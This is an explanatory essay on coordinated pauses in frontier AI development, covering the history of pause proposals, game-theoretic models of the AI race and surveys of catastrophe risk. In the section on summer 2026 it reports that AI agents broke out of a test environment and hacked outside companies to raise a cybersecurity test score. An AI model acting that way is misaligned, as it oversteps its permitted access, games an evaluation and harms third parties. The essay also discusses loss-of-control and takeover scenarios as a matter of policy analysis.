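# Would a coordinated pause in frontier AI development be worthwhile?

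## What is a coordinated pause, and who has asked for one?

A coordinated pause in frontier AI development is an agreement by rival developers or states to temporarily stop making their best AI systems more capable. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date. A handful of American companies build most of them: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese developers are some months behind. Many people who want a pause fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, by which they mean human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. They expect safety research to make that outcome less likely, but think the research needs more time than competition between developers allows.

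A developer cannot easily take that time alone. A company that stops while its rivals carry on may lose customers, staff and investors to them, and a country that stops may face an adversary with much stronger AI. Whether a pause is worthwhile therefore depends both on whether these companies and countries would be better off if they all stopped and on whether an agreement to stop would hold.

### Four ways to slow down

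In a unilateral pause, one developer stops and the others continue. It needs nobody else's consent, but it may have little effect on the field as a whole. Anthropic has said as much about itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on an essay of the same name, quotes the company's remark that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

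A coordinated pause binds all the parties at once. They have to agree on what counts as stopping and what ends the pause, and each needs a way to know that the others have stopped. A breakout is a secret advance by a party that has agreed to pause. The response window is the time the others have to detect a breakout and respond before it becomes decisive.

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities enough for safety work to keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did much to popularize the term. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that pacing allows training and technical progress to continue, but requires that companies take adequate time to align their models (make them behave as people intend) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

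A ban until safety is shown stops development until somebody has made the case that it is safe, so the ban could be permanent. A pause, by contrast, expires unless the parties renew it, and development then resumes.

These categories overlap in practice. A six-week delay by one company is a unilateral pause in a training run, but over a year it also counts as pacing. The distinctions still matter for understanding the politics, because the same person can favour one and reject another.

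### Games, payoffs and hazards

Economists study races like this one as games, which are situations where what each party gets depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Suppose two grocers on the same street are each deciding whether to open on Sundays. If both stay shut, their customers shop on Saturday and both grocers get a day off. If only one opens, it takes some of the other's trade. If both open, each does about as much trade as if both had stayed shut, but neither gets a day off.

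A payoff is what an outcome is worth to a party, which here means the value of a grocer's sales plus any day off. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose the sales at stake are worth more to a grocer than the day off. Then both opening is an equilibrium, because a grocer who shuts alone loses sales worth more than the day off. Both shutting is not an equilibrium, although both grocers prefer it to both opening, because either could do better by opening alone. They are stuck with opening unless something outside the game, such as a Sunday trading law, changes the payoffs.

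Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the AI companies as being in the same position. Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what the racers think they could win and lose. The grocers survive whatever they choose, but the AI racers might not, so their payoffs have to be weighted by the chance of surviving to enjoy them. If a state values an outcome at 100 but sees a 10 percent chance that it brings a catastrophe worth nothing, the weighted payoff is 90.

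That chance builds up over time. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard is 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through one month is 0.99, and the chance of getting through twelve is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.886. The risk over the year is therefore about 11 percent. It is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's 1 percent applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet. Over ten years at the same hazard, the risk reaches 70 percent.

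A pause affects two kinds of hazard differently. State hazard is the danger from having systems of a given capability, such as the danger that somebody uses an existing model for a devastating cyberattack. It lasts as long as the systems exist, even if nobody trains a new one. Step hazard is the danger from each advance to a stronger system, which may have abilities or aims that its developers did not foresee. A pause only postpones the next step, and it leaves the state hazard in place. The chance of catastrophe that remains when development resumes is the residual risk. The value of a pause therefore depends heavily on what people do with the time.

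### From the open letter to the training delay

The first widely known proposal came in March 2023, in an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. The signatories, including Musk, called on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The labs went on training. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what to do with the six months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, and Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

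The letter proposed a pause of fixed length. *Coordinated Pausing*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published later that year, proposes pauses triggered by test results. Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Each time a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and development work, and the other developers would pause related work once notified. They would analyse the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only when they met set safety thresholds.

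GovAI's scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in what could make a developer stop:

- Pausing is voluntary, and only public pressure enforces it.
- Developers agree collectively to pause under certain conditions.
- A single auditor tests the models of several developers, all of whom have agreed to pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

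The paper concludes that the mechanism is promising but faces legal obstacles, above all antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back production. The mechanism also has a technical weakness, because a dangerous model that passes the tests would not trigger a pause.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much more demanding text, the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition had no set end date and was to last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it.

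Until 2026, pressure for a pause came mostly from outside the AI companies. Axios reported that on June 4 of that year Anthropic became the first leading lab to openly ask for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. The company wanted the world to have the option of pausing if it needed to. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro argued that labs should be able to verify that their rivals had stopped, so that no bad actor could secretly jump ahead during the slowdown. OpenAI had taken a different position the day before, saying that democratic governments should decide the pace, not any single lab or interest group.

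The following month, 1,171 employees of the rival labs, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, issued a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not specify when to use them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea and said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

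An accident also moved opinion that summer. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had got out of a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, one of them the AI platform Hugging Face, in an effort to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Amodei gave this incident as one of two reasons for publishing *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The essay has a three-step plan:

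1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

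For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. There is also a limit to how much the democracies could slow down by themselves, because Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China.

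Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Endorsing a direction requires little commitment, and Hassabis added that the details needed working through. David Sacks, who has advised President Donald Trump on AI, promoted the objection that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, arguing that otherwise their proposal was a bid to have regulation written in their favour. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further, with a forced pause and a law against the most advanced AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race is dangerous but doubted that the industry should regulate itself, especially on the advice of the man whose company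 was winning.

Self-regulation followed. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. None of them limits how fast a company may advance. The signatories declared instead that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding, but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Still, a real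 pacing agreement would need outside auditors, so the accord may matter more as groundwork than as a restraint.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as the job done. That same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. The United States and China had agreed a week earlier on a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump showed little interest in going further, asking why a country in the lead would want to do anything. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that remark and Altman's claim that OpenAI was already pacing itself, which "includes sometimes not training a model".

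Anthropic then took a similar step. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the files that make up a trained model. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no incident prompted the decision. In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This does not show how much the delay improves safety, and the delay binds only Anthropic.

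The announcement came in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. Yet Amodei also asks lawmakers to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. For a company at such a threshold, this would be nearly the same as the legally required version of GovAI's scheme. Two days later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic's strategy as not cautious enough. Anthropic hopes to set a standard that its competitors will copy, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers that standard "woefully inadequate" and thinks that setting it doesn't justify racing.

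### What the disagreement turns on

Much of this disagreement is about four factors. The first is the risk that the race ends in catastrophe. Amodei believes that the right choices can make it very small, while Leo Gao of OpenAI, commenting on the July statement, wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. The second is the prize, the extra value of controlling advanced AI beyond surviving. It looks enormous to anyone who believes, as Trump said in September, that the race has no second place. The third is safety progress, the rate at which research and preparation lower the chance of catastrophe at a given capability. Amodei's change of mind since 2023 is largely about this. The fourth is whether each side can trust the other to keep an agreement or, if not, can check that it does.

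## What kind of game are the rivals playing?

Two of the four factors above, the risk of catastrophe and the size of the prize, are enough to work out when AI rivals are stuck racing, as the grocers were stuck opening on Sundays.

### The payoff table

Suppose two equally capable companies or countries each choose once, simultaneously, whether to pause or race. Let Y be the value of surviving and Z the value of the prize. If both pause, development resumes later and they split the prize evenly, so each gets Y + Z/2. If only one races, it takes the whole prize, and the other survives but gets none of it. If both race, each has an even chance of winning the prize, which is again worth Z/2 on average.

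Each side that races causes a catastrophe with probability p, independently of the other. Both sides get a payoff of zero if there is a catastrophe, whoever caused it. Both survive with probability 1 − p if one races and (1 − p)² if both race. If both pause, a residual risk p0 remains, which is zero in the first examples below. One side's payoffs are as follows, and the other side's mirror them.

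| This side's choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | (1 − p0)(Y + Z/2) | (1 − p)Y |
| Race | (1 − p)(Y + Z) | (1 − p)²(Y + Z/2) |

If the rival pauses, racing is better than pausing when (1 − p)(Y + Z) > Y + Z/2. This means p must be below Z/(2(Y + Z)), the temptation threshold. If the rival races, racing is better when (1 − p)²(Y + Z/2) > (1 − p)Y. Dividing both sides by 1 − p and rearranging shows that p must be below Z/(2Y + Z), the keep-up threshold.

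The keep-up threshold is always the higher of the two. There is therefore always a range of risk in which a side should race against a racer but not against a pauser. With Y = 1 and Z = 4, the temptation threshold is 40 percent and the keep-up threshold is 67 percent. These values only illustrate the arithmetic, and the evidence on the real ones comes in the next section. They give these payoffs:

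| Chance that a racer causes catastrophe | Both pause | Race alone | Left behind | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 2.43 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Stag hunt |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.27 | Pausing is always best |
| 0.2 alone, 0.8 in total if both race | 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Chicken |

At a risk of 10 percent, each side does better by racing, whether its rival pauses (4.5 rather than 3) or races (2.43 rather than 0.9). So both race and get 2.43 each, although they would each get 3 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the grocers'.

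At a risk of 50 percent, a side that expects its rival to pause should pause too, since its payoff is 3 if it pauses and 2.5 if it races. A side that expects its rival to race should race, since its payoff is 0.75 if it races and 0.5 if it pauses. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. Pausing together and racing together are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. A side should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is above one in three. The confidence it needs falls quickly as the risk grows, from 59 percent at a risk of 45 percent to only about 7 percent at a risk of 60 percent.

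At 70 percent, pausing is the best choice whatever the rival does. If the rival races, pausing is only slightly better than racing (0.3 versus 0.27), because the rival has already put both sides in great danger.

The first three cases assume that a side is no more reckless when its rival also races. That may be wrong, because a close race could lead both sides to skip safety work, or could start a war. If the total risk is 20 percent when one side races and 80 percent when both do (independent risks would give 36 percent), each side prefers to race if its rival pauses and to pause if its rival races. This is the game of chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In equilibrium one side races and the other stands aside. Each wants to be the one that races, so each has a reason to commit itself early and visibly. If both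 commit to racing, each gets a payoff of 0.6, less than it would get by standing aside while the other raced. When the risk from one side racing alone is 20 percent, the game becomes chicken once the total risk from both racing passes 73 percent.

A bigger prize raises both thresholds, but the temptation threshold never goes above 50 percent. A side that pauses along with its rival already expects half the prize, so racing alone can at most double its payoff, which isn't enough to make up for a risk of dying above 50 percent. This limit holds only if the pause is temporary. Under a permanent ban neither side would ever get the prize, so each would get only the payoff of 1 for surviving. The temptation threshold would then be 80 percent, and below a risk of about 42 percent both sides would rather race each other than accept the ban.

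### Whether a pause is better, and whether it holds

A joint pause can collapse even if it is better for both sides than a joint race. It is better for both if the residual risk is lower than the combined risk of racing, or p0 < 1 − (1 − p)². It holds without enforcement only if neither side would gain by racing alone, which requires (1 − p0)(Y + Z/2) ≥ (1 − p)(Y + Z).

The second condition is much harder to meet. In the stag hunt at a risk of 50 percent, a race between both sides ends in catastrophe 75 percent of the time, so a pause is better for both if it leaves a residual risk below 75 percent. But the pause holds by itself only if the residual risk is at most about 17 percent. Above that, a side would do better to break away. At a risk of 10 percent, the pause never holds by itself, although both sides would still prefer a pause that left a residual risk of, say, 15 percent to a race.

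So a pause might not last even if it would benefit everyone. If rivals would cheat, a pause needs enforcement, but it may still be a good idea. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement has to change the payoffs, for example through penalties that outweigh the gain from cheating. In a stag hunt, it may be enough for each side to see that the other is complying. The section on secret breaches discusses how they could see this.

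### How published models classify the race

People who see the race as a prisoner's dilemma usually assume that being ahead is what counts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this as a formula in which a country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure. The formula omits catastrophe because the paper treats defeat by a rival as immediate and loss of control as something that may come later. Leaving catastrophe out makes a prisoner's dilemma hard to avoid. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, but finds that adding cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

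The risk of a catastrophe gives a side a reason to hold back only if holding back makes the catastrophe less likely. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), waiting has no effect on the chance of disaster, so how bad the disaster would be doesn't affect the decision to race.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. The racers assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman point out that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, and not only because it could end in extinction or loss of control. A state about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack its rival's data centres. An AI able to defeat a superpower's army would threaten its makers' survival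 if they lost control of it, and whoever did control it could overthrow the government at home.

In Katzke and Futerman's example, two states that cooperate get 10 each, two that defect get 1 each, and a state that defects alone gets 2 while the other gets 0. A state should then cooperate if it thinks there is more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will. These payoffs are only illustrative, and the conclusion holds only if the prize for winning is small compared with the value of survival. Katzke and Futerman also show how distrust of a rival can lead even a cautious state to race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, with equally bad results. Racing is then safer, even for a state that wants only to survive.

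*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, tries to find the boundary between the two games. It responds to two people who think a pause cannot hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control equilibrium would be "extremely unstable" in a tight race. Hunter Ash argues that AI allows no equivalent of nuclear deterrence. A country can keep nuclear weapons without firing them, but with advanced AI "making it and 'firing' it are the same action", and no one can retaliate against a rival that secretly builds it and keeps control of it. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent.

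The post assigns a gain to winning, an equal loss to being beaten, a larger loss to doom, and zero to a joint pause. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a 10 percent chance of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The temptation threshold follows the same rule, which is 1/(1 + the ratio of loss to gain). With Y = 1 and Z = 4, a side that races alone stands to gain 2 or lose 3 relative to a joint pause. The ratio is 1.5, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40 percent. For the threshold to fall to the post's 10 percent, the prize would have to be worth only a quarter as much as survival.

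Ash fears being left behind. How bad that outcome is affects how much a side must trust its rival before it pauses, but not the temptation threshold. If subjugation by a rival is as bad as extinction, the side left behind gets nothing. In the stag hunt at 50 percent risk, to justify pausing, a side would then have to be 56 percent sure that its rival will pause too, up from 33 percent. It would still have no reason to race if it knew that its rival was pausing. Ash may therefore be right that a pause is fragile, but the reason is mistrust, which better monitoring could reduce.

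A reader of the post raised a different objection, that the gain from winning might be larger than the loss from doom. A leader could see it that way if they expect to die of old age without advanced AI and to live almost indefinitely with it. This would push the boundary above 50 percent in the post's model, where a joint pause brings none of the benefits of AI.

### RAND's two worlds

Two mathematicians devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), also from RAND, applies it to AI. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing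 risk. One of them is certain to build AGI either way, so the cautious choice is closer to pacing than to a pause.

The country that wins the race receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to x. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which covers misuse, conflict between great powers and loss of control. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than c, and a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt if it is smaller.

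For example, suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 4, and a country can raise its chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent by accelerating alone. Accelerating then gains it 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. If the shared loss is below 1.2, both countries accelerate. If it is above 1.2, both can stay at the baseline as long as each trusts the other to do so. The report's title thus describes only half of its result, and Dasdan (2026) makes the same point when citing it in *The Tragedy of Productivity*.

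In this model, pausing is never the best reply to a rival that accelerates. The danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so the second country adds none by joining in. That also rules out a game of chicken in any realistic case. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. The result therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how risks combine, which deserves more attention than it usually gets.

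### The four worlds of Roussel and colleagues

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to unequal rivals. In its model, two states can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of losing control of it (an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers), or pause, which carries no such risk. A pause in the model means maximum caution, and a state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first.

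Four quantities determine what the states do. The capability gap is the leader's head start. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The cost of lost control, C, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1, and C can be larger than 1. The last quantity is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, which weakens the link between being ahead and winning. Different combinations lead to four "worlds":

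- **Preemption:** both states race, and this is the only equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma falls in this world.
- **Trust:** the states are in a stag hunt.
- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races.

For equally capable states, their formulas give the following boundaries:

| Setting | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
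| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The Trust world lies between the two figures in each row. It is wide in the first row because only the winner's safety level matters, so joining a race adds little danger. More uncertainty lowers both boundaries because cutting corners then does less to raise a state's chance of winning. A state that races alone wins 82 percent of the time in the first row but only 68 percent in the second.

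On this scale, the illustrative payoffs of Y = 1 and Z = 4 give a C of 0.25 in the winner-takes-all case, because the loss from a catastrophe is a quarter of the prize's value. That is far inside the Preemption world. This is consistent with the payoff table, where 15 percent is well below the temptation threshold. The first row would fall outside the Preemption world only if the prize were worth less than about 0.6 times survival.

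A capability gap makes the leader more willing to pause, because it will probably win without cutting corners, and makes the laggard less willing. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time on equal terms and the other settings match the first row, both race when C is below about 1.4, only the laggard races when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, and both pause when it is higher. In this model, a president who believes the lead is safe has less reason to race than one who fears losing it, which doesn't fit well with Trump's question in September about why a country in the lead would want to do anything.

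Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have come to see losing control as worse since 2023, which would bring a moratorium closer. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the first international AI safety summit and new public AI safety institutes. This is decent evidence that concern has grown, but it doesn't show that any government puts C above 1.6, and a government can found a safety institute while racing. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

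### What two players and one choice leave out

There are more than two frontier developers. Suppose that any number of equal sides can race, that racers split the prize, and that Y and Z stay at 1 and 4. With three sides, the range of risk that produces a stag hunt shrinks to 53–57 percent, and with five it disappears. With five sides, a side whose rivals all pause gains by racing at any risk below 64 percent, because its share of a joint pause is only a fifth of the prize. But it will join four racers only if the risk is below 44 percent. Between 44 and 64 percent, some sides race and others stand aside. At a risk of 55 percent per racer, three of the five race, and the chance of catastrophe is 91 percent.

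These figures are illustrations too, but they suggest that two-player models overstate the prospects for pauses that have to include many companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dasdan warns that with more than two actors, racing is always best only if it is an actor's best choice against every mixture of racing and restraint among the others. Comparing a world where all restrain themselves with one where all race doesn't establish this.

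The models also assume that rivals agree about the danger. If one side puts the risk at 50 percent and the other at 10 percent, the less worried side has a reason, under the payoff table, to race whatever its rival does. The more worried side expects this and races as well. A pause may therefore require persuading the most optimistic party rather than the average one.

Treating each state as a single player also leaves out domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government is also playing against the other party, with a presidential election every four years, and may care more about that game. They don't model the option of continuing development with more safety work, though they expect it to be rational under some narrow conditions. That option is roughly what Amodei calls pacing, so the models don't cover the policy with the most support among AI companies.

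Finally, real rivals choose repeatedly. They can watch each other, retaliate and change their minds as the danger becomes clearer. In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) derives conditions under which many developers would keep cooperating in such a setting. A later section discusses these repeated games.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some idea of how much the sequence of moves can matter. It analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and brought a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

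Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups, although people who behaved as the payoff table assumes would have been more careful at 90 percent. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict unsafe choices either. The best predictor was whether the opponent had just made an unsafe choice. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this result was significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Both patterns come from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had found nothing. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment can't show how people would act if one player's recklessness could ruin both.

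## How large is the risk, and how much is winning worth?

The payoff table needs realistic values for p, the risk from each side that races, and for Z, the prize, relative to the value of surviving. Many people have estimated something close to p, with answers ranging from well under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent. Estimates of Z rest more on argument than on data.

### Estimates of the risk

The most recent panel forecasts, from May and June 2026, were made for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. AI experts estimated the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate assuming slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and another assuming rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

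The largest sample comes from 2023, when the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues. It asked 1,321 of them how likely progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put an adapted version of the question to an audience at Harvard.

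A forecasting tournament in 2022 compared AI experts with superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting near-term events. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the results. Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects figures from well-known people.

| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate (median for groups) |
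|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Harvard audience, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | About 50% |
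| Dario Amodei | Catastrophe for civilization | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | "Doom", variously defined | 10–20% |
| Elon Musk | "Doom", variously defined | About 20% |

The researchers' answers varied widely around the medians. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of answers in 2023 ranged from 0 to 70 percent. The mean was 16 percent, about three times the usual headline figure of 5 percent. A government that found every respondent equally credible should use the mean, because it gives each answer equal weight.

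Some insiders expect the danger soon. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent (quoted in Shendruk 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). Spread evenly over the decade, that is about 1 percent a year. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (reported that week in Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

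### Why the numbers differ

Estimates of the risk vary partly because people define catastrophe differently. Amodei's estimate covers anything that goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025), which is broader than extinction. A study described by the University of Queensland (2026) used an even broader definition, under which a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count. Its experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic results within five years if nobody acts.

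The estimates also depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts gave different researchers different versions of its question. The median answer was 5 percent for the general version and 10 percent for a version limited to disasters caused by human inability to control AI. The general version includes those disasters, so its median should have been at least as high.

The results also depend on who answers. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which probably explains much of its pessimism. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey because so many questions took what he called an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only 15 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. If those who were worried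 were more likely to respond, the survey's estimate of the risk would be too high.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives fairly convincing evidence that alarmed researchers probably didn't produce the headline figure. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95 percent of the people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5 percent, as everyone else. But many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the subject, and AI Impacts itself treats the numbers as rough estimates.

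Some of the disagreement would remain even with better definitions and more careful thought. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI risk discuss their differences. At the end, the concerned group still put the risk at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

Track records don't settle who is right either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the first 38 questions to be resolved from the 2022 tournament and found no clear relation between people's accuracy and their views on long-term risk. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters' low estimate is a reason not to treat their 0.38 percent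 as the sensible default, though a person can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

Hinton says that anyone who gives such a figure, himself included, is "really just making a wild guess". Published guesses may also influence later ones. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published polls. An official who asks a chatbot for the odds will therefore get an answer close to 10 percent, and may wrongly conclude that there is a consensus.

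### From the estimates to the payoff table

These figures give the total risk from everyone's AI development, while p is the risk added by each side that races. If two equally dangerous sides together create a risk of 10 percent, each contributes only about 5 percent. Likewise, if a researcher's answer of 70 percent is the total for two such sides, each contributes about 45 percent. With Y = 1 and Z = 4, the game is then a stag hunt, whereas a p of 70 percent would seem to make pausing always best.

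There is also an error in the opposite direction, because most of the questions cover all possible futures, including those in which progress stalls or governments step in. The risk given an all-out race should be higher. The 2026 panel's forecast for 2100 supports this, since it was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. Forecasters on both sides of the argument said that speed raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. But a pause differs from slow progress, and nobody asked the panel how much risk would remain after one.

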